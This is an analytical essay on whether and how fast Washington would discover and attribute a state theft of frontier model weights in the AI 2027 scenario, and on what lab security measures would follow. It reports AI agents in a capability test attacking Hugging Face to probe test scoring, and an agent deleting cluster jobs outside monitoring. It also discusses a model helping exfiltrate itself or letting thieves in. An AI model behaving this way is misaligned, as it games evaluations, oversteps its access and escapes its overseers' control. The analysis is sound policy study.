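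OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and a minor incident gets less attention than the loss of a company's best model. OpenAI was also reporting its own fault, which gave it a reason to delay that the victim of a theft does not have. But a victim may have other reasons to delay. OpenBrain loses much of its freedom when it calls the White House, so its leaders could reasonably want to be certain first.

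Even so, the Medicare case is relevant to a theft of weights in two ways. Services Australia learned of the break-in from OpenAI's email, not from its own monitoring. OpenAI, which was running the agent, had records of the break-in but found it only through a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

### The odds of discovery by a given day

A simple model turns these delays into probabilities. If the chance of discovery is the same every day, then

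P(found by day t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

where m is the median time to discovery, the day by which half of such thefts have come to light. After m days the chance that the theft is still secret is one half. After another m days it is one quarter, and so on. The table applies the formula to Mandiant's two medians and to two round numbers. The last column, 180 days, takes a theft in February 2027 to August, when the White House in *AI 2027* grasps how fast AI research is moving.

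| Median time to discovery | Chance by day 1 | Chance by day 30 | Chance by day 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days (all Mandiant cases) | 5% | 77% | over 99% |
| 30 days | 2% | 50% | 98% |
| 122 days (Mandiant espionage cases) | 0.6% | 16% | 64% |
| 300 days | 0.2% | 7% | 34% |

Discovery on the first day is unlikely in every row. If Dean's "within a month" means a 50% chance of discovery by then, the median time to discovery is 30 days and the chance on day one is about 2%. If it means a 90% chance, the median is about nine days and the chance on day one is about 7%.

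The model is unfair to *AI 2027* in one respect. A traffic monitor does not have the same chance of success every day, because it either flags the transfer at the time or probably misses it for good. A better formula gives the alarm its own probability, a, and uses the daily chance only when the alarm fails:

P(found by day t) = a + (1 − a) × (1 − 2^(−t/m))

If the alarm works 40% of the time and the median time to discovery after a failed alarm is 300 days, the chance of discovery is about 40% on the first day, 44% after a month and 60% after six months. Nearly all of the first month's chance comes from the alarm, so the dispute over how quickly the Americans would know is mostly about how likely the alarm is to work. For a fast theft with no attempt at secrecy, a probability above one half seems reasonable. For a patient thief with an insider's help, it could be close to zero.

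Dwell-time figures also leave out undiscovered intrusions, since Mandiant can measure only the cases it investigates, so the real delay is longer than the published one. If 40% of espionage intrusions were never discovered, a median of 122 days among the rest would mean a median of about 315 days overall. If more than half were never discovered, there would be no median, because the typical intrusion would have no discovery date. Nobody knows the true share, but RAND's observation that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years suggests that it is not small.

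An AI company that knows exactly which file a rival wants should be better at detecting theft than the average victim in Mandiant's statistics, so the comparison with espionage in general may be too pessimistic. But the top-priority state operations that RAND describes are also better than average. For a quiet theft, the rows for 122 and 300 days seem a fairer guide than the first two, and they give a one-third to two-thirds chance that the theft is still secret in August.

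### Clues in the rival's own models

Washington could also learn of a theft from what the rival does next, such as the sudden improvement that American intelligence sees in the AI Futures Project's story. But such a jump could come from stolen weights, stolen methods, a large delivery of chips or a good idea at DeepCent. Distillation is somewhat easier to check because the rival's questions pass through the American company's servers. To judge the other explanations, analysts would need to know how fast DeepCent normally improves, which is harder to estimate once AI is speeding up research everywhere. They might also see nothing, since a stolen model used only as a researcher inside DeepCent would never appear in public.

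If the rival does release a model, investigators can test whether it descends from the stolen one. Given the same opening words, a retrained copy picks the same next word as the original more often than an unrelated model would. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a statistical test based on this. The test gives both models the same prompts, counts how often their answers agree, and compares the count with the agreement between unrelated models. A count well above that baseline is evidence of descent. The test requires only querying the models, not access to their weights.

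In two collections totaling more than 600 models, 90 to 95% of the models that the test marked as descendants were descendants, and it found 80 to 90% of all the true ones. But the largest model tested had 4 billion parameters, and Agent-2 would have roughly a thousand times as many. DeepCent would also have a strong reason to hide where its model came from, which most developers who adapt public models do not. It would have a great deal of computing power for further training, which might erase the resemblance.

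Because OpenBrain had not released Agent-2, a rival could not have distilled it through customer accounts, as it could a public model. A strong match between the rival's model and Agent-2 would therefore be hard to explain without some kind of theft, though it might not show whether the thieves took the weights or a large store of the model's answers.

A dispute in China in July 2025 suggests how such a result might be received. An anonymous group called HonestAGI compared the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro model with those of a model from Alibaba's Qwen family, both of which anyone could download. It reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in their layers and concluded that Huawei had built its model on Alibaba's. Huawei's laboratory denied this and said it had developed the model itself. The finding did not settle the matter, even though the group had both sets of weights. American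 investigators would probably have only the answers of a model that DeepCent chose to release.

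## Would the thief be identified?

Suppose the alarm works and OpenBrain learns the same morning that someone has copied Agent-2. The "unmistakable" signs of a state operation in *AI 2027* are evidence of the thieves' ability. The planning, money and skill behind a break-in can suggest that a government paid for it. Before retaliating, the President also needs to know which government it was, whether its leaders ordered it, and how sure his advisers are. Then he has to decide whether to accuse anyone publicly.

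Doubts about these answers compound. Suppose the President's advisers are 95% sure that a state did it. If it was a state, they are 85% sure it was China, and if it was China, they are 90% sure its leaders gave the order. They should be only about 73% sure that China's leaders ordered the theft. A President who heard only the 95% figure would greatly overestimate the strength of the case against China's leaders.

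Whether a state ordered the theft can be the hardest thing to establish. A state can hide its role by giving the work to hackers outside the government, which *Honing Cyber Attribution* treats as an obstacle to holding such states responsible. Similarly, prosecutors in Linwei Ding's trial knew who had taken Google's files but could not prove the link to the Chinese government that the espionage charges required. A President, however, does not have to meet a court's standard of proof. DeepCent is also close to the Chinese state by February 2027, so Beijing could hardly claim that a private company had acted alone.

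### Attribution by degrees

Rid and Buchanan (2014) argue in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* that investigators reach conclusions with varying degrees of confidence, rather than simply solving a case or failing to, and that governments decide how much confidence is enough to act on. Technical analysts work out how the intruders got in and what they did. Other analysts combine this with other intelligence and test competing explanations. Senior officials then judge who was responsible and why. Uncertainty tends to grow at each stage, since server records may show how a file was taken but rarely show a motive.

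Intruders can be traced because they reuse code and servers from earlier operations, keep office hours, and make mistakes. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese army officers with hacking, and prosecutors noted that the group's activity stopped at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, matching business hours in Shanghai. Working hours and traces of a language in the code are easy to fake, but links to a real person are harder. A researcher at the security company CrowdStrike connected a hacker's nickname to a man called Chen Ping, found his online photo album, and used the pictures to place him at the headquarters of a Chinese army unit in Shanghai.

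Clues like these take time to collect, and the active part of the Agent-2 theft lasts under two hours, which leaves little to study. But Chinese intelligence has been inside OpenBrain for years, so investigators might be able to match the theft to earlier break-ins already traced to China. A fast theft also gives the thieves less time to hide evidence.

The insider could be the best lead. Someone with legitimate access helped the thieves, and OpenBrain can find out whose account they used. *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate* (2025) notes in its review of attribution methods that people on the inside can provide direct evidence of who was responsible. But the technical note to *AI 2027* allows for an insider who was coerced or did not know about the theft. An unwitting employee could tell the FBI very little, and a recruited one might be wrong about which country was paying.

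Intelligence agencies can add evidence that no company has. In 1998 American investigators discovered a long series of intrusions into the Defense Department, NASA and several universities, later known as Moonlight Maze. The investigators began with the digital traces, then added intercepted communications, human sources, and old aerial images of suspect buildings to see whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment. This evidence let them blame the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Rid and Buchanan conclude that only states can attribute the most sophisticated operations with high certainty.

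They also write that the quality of attribution is limited by the resources and time available and by the skill of the adversary. After the theft of Agent-2, the White House would have ample resources, but it would have only a few weeks and would face one of the best intelligence services in the world. Political bias could also distort the findings. An administration that already sees itself in an arms race with China would be inclined to read ambiguous evidence as pointing to China, and its analysts would know what answer their superiors expected.

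### Who could use the model

*Tipping the Scales* (Lindsay 2015) offers the best reason to think that Washington would identify the thief. It seeks to explain why anonymous attacks are common against minor targets and rare against major ones. Attackers depend on deception, which is harder to keep up in a larger operation. A valuable target usually takes more people and preparation, so the attacker has more chances to make a mistake. The victim also has more reason to investigate thoroughly and to punish whoever was responsible. In Lindsay's formal model, deterrence therefore works best for the most valuable targets and usually fails for the rest.

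The theft of a frontier model fits this argument well. It is a large operation against a very valuable target, and only a few states have enough chips to do much research with the stolen model. In *AI 2027*, Russian spies routinely steal training methods from American companies, but Russia has no notable AI project and can do little with them. China has a large stock of chips and a company that urgently needs a better model. Even without evidence from the network, an analyst would probably suspect China first.

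But Russia is also trying to steal Agent-2, which shows that a state can want a model it couldn't use well. Russia might hope to trade the file to Beijing or study the model for weaknesses. And if the test is who could use the weights best, the suspects should include OpenBrain's American competitors, which are three to nine months behind and are building giant data centres. Few people would suspect them of something so risky, but that is a judgment about their likely behaviour, since they have the chips to use the weights.

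Lindsay's argument also fits coercion better than theft, because an attacker who wants to force a victim to do something has to make a demand, which is a clue, while a thief who only wants a copy can stay silent. Lindsay's later book, *Age of Deception* (2025), treats hacking as a form of secret statecraft. In a review of the book, *A First Step to Unpacking Cyber, Deception, and Intelligence Contests*, Healey (2026) notes that the Pentagon was already unsure in 1998 whether such operations belonged with intelligence or with warfare. Stealing weights is intelligence work, and a quiet theft would be much harder to attribute than the crude operation in the scenario.

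### Hiding behind the usual suspect

If everyone expects China to be the thief, other thieves can take advantage of that. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, model a defender who faces several possible attackers and may respond to an attack that never happened, miss one that did, or blame the wrong attacker.

The defender starts with a view of how likely each suspect was to attack, then updates it on the evidence. With only China and Russia as suspects, the calculation is

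P(China | evidence) = (c × e_C) / (c × e_C + r × e_R)

where c and r are the initial probabilities that China or Russia did it, and e_C and e_R are the chances of finding this evidence if each was guilty. Suppose that analysts initially think China nine times as likely as Russia, and then find servers that Chinese hackers have used before. If that evidence were ten times as likely after a Chinese theft as after a Russian one, China's probability would rise from 90% to about 99%. If Russia could copy Chinese habits perfectly, the evidence would be equally likely either way and the probability would stay at 90%. An analyst who did not allow for imitation would be overconfident.

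When one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and everyone else less. The others are then harder to deter and attack more often. Baliga and colleagues also find that the most aggressive attackers, and those whose attacks are easiest to attribute, are the most likely to be imitated. China would be an attractive country to imitate in a theft of American AI, because Washington already expects it to steal.

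Hackers have made real attacks appear to come from other countries. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses to shift suspicion to North Korea. Russian hackers have also used Iranian tools. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq, the Defense Department discovered intrusions into its networks that appeared to come from Abu Dhabi. It initially blamed Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

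The teenagers' case is the most worrying for the scenario, because officials already had a crisis with Iraq in mind when they found the intrusions. Investigators today have better tools and far more experience, but they have made mistakes more recently too. In 2018, the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt to get into its voter database, but hackers hired by the party's Michigan branch were simulating an attack.

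How sure a President should be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If punishing the right country brings a gain G and punishing the wrong one brings a loss L, he should act only when the probability of guilt is above L / (G + L). That threshold is 50% if the loss equals the gain, and 90% if the loss is nine times as large. Asking for extra security staff at OpenBrain does little harm if China is innocent, but sabotaging China's leading AI project could start a conflict with a nuclear power over a theft it didn't commit.

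*A Comprehensive Survey of Advanced Persistent Threat Attribution* (2024) lists escalation among the dangers of a wrong or premature accusation. NSI's *Deterrence in Cyberspace* (2019) illustrates this danger with a hypothetical in which a limited intrusion leads to the deaths of two dozen Chinese coders and nearly to a war. The National Interest's *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works* uses a similar hypothetical about stolen military secrets to argue against focusing only on China and Russia and against retaliating hard after every attack.

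Better detection can even weaken deterrence. If OpenBrain's monitors caught more thefts without identifying the thieves, the President would face more thefts he did not dare to act on, and rivals would notice. Baliga and colleagues find that deterrence improves when a defender detects more attacks in general, but can weaken when the extra attacks it detects are hard to attribute.

### Sony and SolarWinds

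The 2014 hack of Sony Pictures, the film studio, gives an idea of how long attribution takes. On 24 November employees found threats on their screens and their computers disabled. The hackers published internal emails and later threatened cinemas that planned to show *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill North Korea's leader. On 19 December, 25 days after the attack came to light, the FBI blamed the North Korean government, citing similarities to code, servers and tools from earlier North Korean operations. President Obama promised a proportional response that day and imposed new sanctions on 2 January 2015.

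The SolarWinds operation was much quieter. Hackers hid their code in updates to network software from SolarWinds, a Texas company, and customers began installing the updates in spring 2020. The security company FireEye found the operation while investigating its own break-in, and it became public on 13 December. Mike Pompeo, the Secretary of State, blamed Russia five days later. The next day President Trump suggested that it might have been China. On 5 January 2021, four American security and intelligence agencies jointly called the operation "likely Russian in origin". The US government formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service on 15 April, 123 days after the operation became public, and announced sanctions and the expulsion of ten diplomats.

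In both the Sony and SolarWinds cases, the government took a little over three weeks to officially assign blame, so it is believable that American officials could privately reach a judgment within the few weeks that *AI 2027* allows. Sony was an easier case than a weight theft would be, because the hackers made threats that pointed to a motive. SolarWinds is the closer comparison because it was espionage by a capable state. The government's first joint statement on SolarWinds qualified its attribution with the word "likely", and the formal response took another hundred days, partly because a new President took office in between.

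Trump's remark about China also matters because the SolarWinds evidence already pointed to Russia. A President can disagree with his officials about who was responsible, and in the days after a theft his opinion may count for more than theirs.

### An exercise with an unknown attacker

RAND has tested how people playing the President's advisers behave when they do not know who is responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and had 11 to 14 participants, who played the senior members of the National Security Council, while a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

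In the first turn, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. Participants discussed what to recommend to the President. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed. The United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking Beijing to cooperate closely against a rogue AI. The last column of the table applies the same reasoning to stolen weights, which the exercise did not cover.

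| Suspect | What participants favoured in the exercise | What the same logic suggests after a weight theft |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Pressure on DeepCent and Beijing |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China | A joint search for the thieves and the file |
| A rogue AI | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks | Ask every country with large data centres, including China, to look for running copies |

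Participants also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as better protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might have been compromised. After a weight theft, the equivalent would be to protect the next model and take no action against DeepCent until the evidence was better.

The exercise is limited evidence because it had only four runs and participants were responding to 26 deaths, which create much more pressure to act than a copied file does. The designers also deliberately withheld the attacker's identity, so Smith and colleagues cannot show how often a real government would be unsure of it. But the exercise did show that whom participants blamed largely determined how they responded. Participants asked for better ways to trace an AI agent to its owner and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack.

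### A suspect inside the company

These questions became practical in July 2026. From 11 to 13 July, intruders attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how OpenAI found on 20 July that the intruders were probably a group of its AI agents, which had been taking part in a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their reports on 26 August.

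About 700 agents joined the attack, according to METR, and they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored. Nobody had ordered the attack, so there was no government behind it to identify. The size of the attack also bears on the "unmistakable" signs in *AI 2027*. On RAND's scale, a routine operation by a leading state involves about 100 people for a year. An AI agent is not equivalent to a person, but when a company can accidentally send hundreds of agents against a target for three days, a large and well-organised attack is weaker evidence of a government than it used to be.

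Agent-2 should therefore have been a suspect in its own theft. OpenBrain's safety team had found a month earlier that it might be able to escape and hide, but nobody in the story asks whether the model arranged the transfer. OpenBrain could check the records of what its copies of Agent-2 had been doing. OpenAI reached its own finding four days after Hugging Face's disclosure, which suggests that such a check can be fast, though it was slow after the Medicare break-in.

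OpenBrain would have a reason to prefer the explanation that China stole the model. A theft by spies would make the company a victim that could ask for government help, whereas an escape would mean it had lost control of its own product, and the President might shut the project down. Officials who relied on OpenBrain to investigate would need some way to check its findings.

Both explanations could be partly true. In the AI Futures Project's later scenario, Chinese hackers steal Agent-4 because Agent-4 lets them in. Investigators who traced that theft to China would have identified the thief correctly but missed that the model had helped, which was the greater danger.

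### Knowing and staying silent

A government may be certain who was responsible and still not say so publicly. Publishing intelligence can reveal its source, and Rid and Buchanan note that officials tend to err on the side of secrecy. In an October 2012 speech, Secretary of Defense Leon Panetta discussed a destructive attack on the Saudi state oil company and mentioned Iran a few paragraphs later. Journalists took this as an accusation, but he never directly linked the two. The US government's response to the theft of millions of personnel records from the Office of Personnel Management, discovered in 2015, was also muted.

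When governments do make accusations, they often rely on evidence they will not share. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Understanding transnational attribution*, this leaves persistent questions about how they reached their findings. After the FBI blamed North Korea for the Sony attack, several private security researchers publicly doubted that North Korea was responsible. American officials later told the New York Times that the National Security Agency had been inside North Korean networks before the attack, which helped explain why the government was so confident.

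In the Agent-2 case, the best evidence might come from an American source inside DeepCent who had seen the stolen model running. Washington could not make that evidence public without endangering the source. The President would have to choose between convincing the world and continuing to learn what DeepCent was doing with the model.

There are also good reasons to speak openly. Rid and Buchanan argue that publishing details makes an accusation more credible, lets outside experts improve on it, and helps other potential victims defend themselves. Publishing can also disrupt the attackers. After the security company Mandiant exposed a Chinese army hacking unit in February 2013, the unit's known activity stopped for 41 days and stayed below its usual level until nearly 160 days after the report.

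*AI 2027* avoids part of this problem because the President never publicly accuses China. To order a secret cyberattack on DeepCent, he and his advisers only need to believe that China stole the weights. But everyone would see American forces moving around Taiwan, and allies would want to know the reason.

The attribution step therefore needs separate odds for private belief and public accusation. If China stole the weights quickly and crudely with an insider's help, and investigators had fresh records, an 80% chance that Washington would privately blame China within a month seems reasonable. If someone discovered a quiet theft months later, after the company had deleted its logs, 50% might be too high. A public accusation would be less likely in both cases, and least likely if the evidence came from a spy whom Washington wanted to keep in place.

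## Tighter laboratory security and closer military ties

Tighter security depends less on attributing the theft than any other part of the American response does, and it comes first in *AI 2027*. How much and how quickly a real company could improve its security depends on how secure it already is.

### Where the laboratories stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3, the level on RAND's scale meant to stop criminals and insiders but not states. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* says that the newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter and that Reuters could not confirm the report. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied the two companies' security, put them slightly lower, saying they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Gupta's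 *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. Newmoney's *Financial Times*, a Greek account of the article, points out that the rating is an estimate of how well the companies could resist a theft, not evidence that one has happened.

Anthropic had acknowledged much the same gap in August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, describes protections that Anthropic designed to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. They do not cover sophisticated insiders or state hackers who exploit software flaws nobody else has found. Anthropic maintains that no leading developer can stop such attackers yet (Free Press Journal, 2026).

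The company lists ten controls on its weights, including caps on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to the file, and hourly logins for the most powerful cloud accounts. It blacked out its caveats on six of the ten without saying which, so outsiders cannot judge how well the controls work.

Two incidents at Anthropic are relevant to the insider problem. In April 2026 a few contractors at data-labelling firms obtained a key that let them use Mythos Preview, one of the company's strongest models, for about two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and cut off access within 90 minutes, and that nobody took any weights. In the other incident, an AI agent working for an employee deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. The company's monitoring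 did not cover that employee's agents, and staff noticed only because the jobs had disappeared. According to rud.is, the monitoring still misses some employees on such clusters.

Both companies are a little behind the timetable in *AI 2027*. Dean scores OpenBrain at 2.7 in December 2025 and 3.3 in December 2026, and a straight line between those scores reaches SL3 in mid-2026. If the real companies are only now approaching SL3, they are about six months late. The comparison is loose, because Dean's levels have an exact definition and nobody has published how the newspaper's sources arrived at theirs.

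The models, on the other hand, are ahead of forecast. Dean expected a perfect score in December 2026 on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking problems from professional competitions. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony to a House subcommittee by the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that Mythos Preview had solved every task by April. American officials have since disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software able to break some of the encryption that protects banks and government secrets. The National Security Agency called this a "significant threat", although it and other officials added that the risk was not immediate or widespread. A state that stole such a model could use it against the American government's communications, even without enough chips to speed up its research.

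Anthropic expects its model weights to become harder to protect. It is adding computing capacity at several providers, some with weaker security than others, and it thinks AI is improving attackers' skills faster than defenders can respond. It also thinks that blocking other ways to copy its models, for example by making distillation harder, makes stealing the weights comparatively more attractive.

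### From SL3 to SL5 in a year

OpenBrain moves towards SL4 because of the theft. Dean forecasts the following security levels for weights and for algorithmic secrets, along with the size of the best American model and the number of OpenBrain employees with broad access to its recent secrets.

| | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain, weights | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
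| OpenBrain, secrets | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| DeepCent, weights | 1.2 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| OpenBrain staff with access to secrets | 1,500 | 2,000 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Size of the best model | 4 TB | 8 TB | 10 TB | 8 TB | 5 TB |

OpenBrain's weights reach SL4 about three months after the theft and SL5 about ten months after it. Dean allows twelve months for moving from SL3 to SL5 and thinks private companies would need a lot of government support to do it. He expects China to reach SL5 a few months sooner. Most of DeepCent's computing power is in one guarded zone, while OpenBrain's data centres are far apart, and Beijing has helped with security since mid-2026 because it fears American cyberattacks.

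Twelve months is fast compared with progress since 2024. Dean put the leading American companies at about 2.2 in December 2024. If they are now at about 3, they have gained 0.8 of a level in two years, and OpenBrain would have to climb four or five times as fast. The steps also get harder, since an SL5 attacker has a hundred times the budget of an SL4 one. But OpenBrain has Washington's money and expertise, as well as thousands of AI workers that can write and check security software, and no company has yet tried this with that much help.

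### What the security professionals expected

Dean based several of these figures on two polls. In November 2024, 27 people at a security workshop in Berkeley answered three questions by agreeing, disagreeing or staying neutral. In January 2025, ten participants in an online session gave probabilities.

| Statement | Result |
|---|---|
| A state will most likely steal a frontier American model before 2030 | 78% agreed, 7% disagreed |
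| No company will reach SL5 for its weights without legal pressure and government help | 63% agreed, 19% disagreed |
| If AI security became the top defence priority, with over $100 billion, SL5 would take under six months | 22% agreed, 56% disagreed |
| If a state stole weights in 2027, Washington would find out in under a month | 46.9% likely |
| If Washington learned that China had stolen a model with a perfect Cybench score, it would urgently raise security to SL5 within six months | 32.8% likely |
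| A data centre cluster the size of OpenAI's Stargate will meet SL5 before 2028 | 41.5% likely |

The fourth row shows the basis for Dean's forecast that Washington would learn of the theft "within a month". He raised the participants' 46.9% slightly, so he probably meant about even odds.

The fifth row is the only poll result about the American response. Participants gave Washington a one-in-three chance of an urgent push to SL5 within six months, even if it knew that China had taken a very capable hacking model. Multiplying this by the 46.9% gives about 15% for a theft that Washington discovers within a month and answers with such a push. The two questions had slightly different conditions, so the product is only a rough guide. Dean converted the 32.8% from a six-month estimate to a twelve-month one. He also raised the 41.5% because AI and government involvement both advance unusually fast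 in the scenario, and so arrived at SL5 by the end of 2027.

The samples are very small, and people who attend AI security workshops probably worry about theft more than most of their colleagues. The respondents also answered before any model had a perfect Cybench score. Mythos Preview now has one, so the fifth question describes a theft that could happen today.

### How upload limits work

The quickest improvement OpenBrain makes is to cap how fast data can leave its data centres. If a file has size S and the cap is R, the file takes

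T = S / R

to get out. Agent-3 takes up ten terabytes, or 10 trillion bytes, and 90 days contain about 7.8 million seconds. A cap of about 1.3 megabytes a second therefore keeps the file inside for 90 days. That is about ten megabits a second, slower than many home internet connections. At the 100 gigabytes a second that the scenario gives a whole data centre, the same file could leave in under two minutes.

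A bandwidth cap can work without making theft impossible if it slows the transfer enough that the stolen model is out of date when it arrives. In August 2027 DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain. A copy that took three months to arrive would be a model from May, older than what DeepCent could already match with its own work, so stealing it would hardly be worth the risk.

The cap helps less when the file is smaller, and Dean expects the best models to shrink in the second half of 2027 as research makes them more efficient. The table shows how long files of different sizes would take to transfer at 1.3 megabytes a second, and the cap that would restore the full 90 days for each.

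| File | Time to leave | Cap needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 TB (Agent-3) | 90 days | 1.3 MB a second |
| 8 TB (Dean's forecast for August 2027) | 72 days | 1.0 MB a second |
| 5 TB (Dean's forecast for December 2027) | 45 days | 0.64 MB a second |
| 3 TB (Agent-2) | 27 days | 0.39 MB a second |
| 1 TB | 9 days | 0.13 MB a second |

At five terabytes, the stolen copy would be about six weeks old, two weeks newer than DeepCent's own work, and theft would become worthwhile again. Compression has the same effect. If engineers could store each weight in half a byte instead of a whole one without hurting the model much, the file size and the waiting time would both halve. The reviewer who expected China to steal a second model raised this objection. The company can respond by lowering the cap, but only while its own work still fits under it.

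An internal model's traffic would probably fit under OpenBrain's cap of 1.3 megabytes a second. At three kilobytes a reply, that allows about 430 replies a second, or 37 million a day, far more than OpenBrain's researchers could read. A popular public service needs much more. OpenBrain avoids the problem by keeping Agent-2 and Agent-3 to itself and selling a smaller model, Agent-3-mini. Real companies often sell their larger model. Anthropic's public model Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which only invited users can reach, according to rud.is. Anthropic's servers therefore hold the full file while sending text to many customers, and a cap as tight as OpenBrain's would cut those customers off.

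A cap also protects only against theft over the network. RAND's security levels cover physical theft too, so the company has to control who enters the building and what they carry out.

### Who pays for the delay

Reaching the higher levels would take more than a cap. Rosen told the Financial Times that the companies would have to cut important systems off from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees near the weights, and that this could slow their research. In *AI 2027*, the cap does OpenBrain little harm, and neither does losing staff, because its AIs already do most of the coding. A company that lost staff in the same way in 2026 would still need them.

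Companies hesitate because the measures slow research. Suppose they slow it by 10%, or about five weeks a year, and a theft would wipe out a six-month (26-week) lead over China. The measures would then be worth the delay to the United States if they cut the chance of a theft that year by more than 20 percentage points. With state hackers as capable as RAND describes, a reduction that large seems quite possible.

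OpenBrain also has American competitors, which would not slow down just because it did. In *AI 2027* they are three to nine months behind, so OpenBrain would keep its lead after a five-week delay. In the AI Futures Project's later scenario they are one month behind, and the same delay would lose OpenBrain first place. Each company has a reason to wait for the others to act first, even if all of them would be safer acting together.

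A rule that applies to every company removes that problem. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, told the Financial Times that the laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Rosen put more emphasis on government help, such as access to classified threat assessments and security specialists. The two proposals complement each other, because a company cannot defend itself against methods that only the intelligence agencies know about, and an agency has little reason to share secrets that a company is free to ignore.

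### Officials inside the company

The officials on OpenBrain's security team and the clearances in its defence contract are largely meant to guard against insiders. Participants in Dean's January poll estimated a 51% chance that 200 top researchers in an American government project would include at least one spy or coerced person, even after the government had picked the researchers to avoid this. They estimated about 32% for a Chinese project.

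If each person is equally likely to be compromised, with probability p, the chance of at least one among n people is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a group of 200 people has a 51% chance of including at least one spy, each person has about a 0.36% chance of being one. At that rate, the chance is about 66% for a group of 300 and about 30% for a group of 100. OpenBrain had 2,000 people with broad access to its secrets at the end of 2026, so it would almost certainly have had a spy. Officials can check people's backgrounds, but reducing the number of people with access may help more, and a company can do that on its own.

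Vetting also harms particular people, such as the foreign employees whom OpenBrain dismisses. Babel's *FT*, a Ukrainian summary of a 2025 Financial Times report, mentions worries about rising xenophobia in real American technology companies, which employ many skilled people of Asian origin.

Closer military ties could also make theft more likely. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion piece, warns that the risk of Chinese sabotage grows as companies like OpenAI and Anthropic work with defence contractors. The same reasoning applies to espionage, since a foreign agency that steals a model the Pentagon uses learns something about the Pentagon.

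### Which powers, and how fast

Washington takes nearly every early step in *AI 2027* by changing its contract with OpenBrain. Even the joint committee that decides on Agent-4 in October is created this way. Contract changes are quick because they need only the agreement of both sides. OpenBrain agrees because it does not want to anger the executive branch, but a company with less to fear could refuse.

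The Defense Production Act gives the President some powers that do not require companies' consent, as long as Congress keeps renewing them. He can put government orders ahead of a company's other customers and demand information from it. In October 2023 President Biden used the act to make developers of the most powerful models report how they protected their weights, and gave his officials 90 days to set this up. The reporting rule did not require any particular level of security, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

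Taking over a company, or moving its data centres to a competitor, would be much harder to defend in court. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. A new law could settle the question but would probably take many months, while DeepCent needs about one month to get Agent-2 running well. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that federal rules count the theft of a covered model's weights as a "critical safety incident". Such a definition would at least save Congress from writing one during a crisis.

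Government advisers could therefore be inside a willing company within days. Clearances would take longer. The most sensitive ones ordinarily take many months, so meeting OpenBrain's two-month deadline for its whole staff would require an exceptional effort. Even with government help, Dean has OpenBrain reach SL5 only about ten months after the theft. The President could announce the whole package in the week of the theft, but it would remain unfinished for most of 2027.

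### Closer ties without a theft

The Pentagon became involved with AI companies without a theft to prompt it. By August 2025 Anthropic had a $200 million deal with the Department of Defense to develop models for government use, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. Anthropic also worked with the national nuclear laboratories and set up an advisory council that included two former senators, a former deputy director of the CIA and a former acting secretary of defence.

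That relationship broke down in early 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, and the company refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries. Washington was thus ready to use such strong measures against a leading laboratory over contract terms, with no stolen model involved. The dispute also shows a weakness in relying on contracts for security, because once the government drives a company out of defence work, it can no longer use a defence contract to make that company protect its weights.

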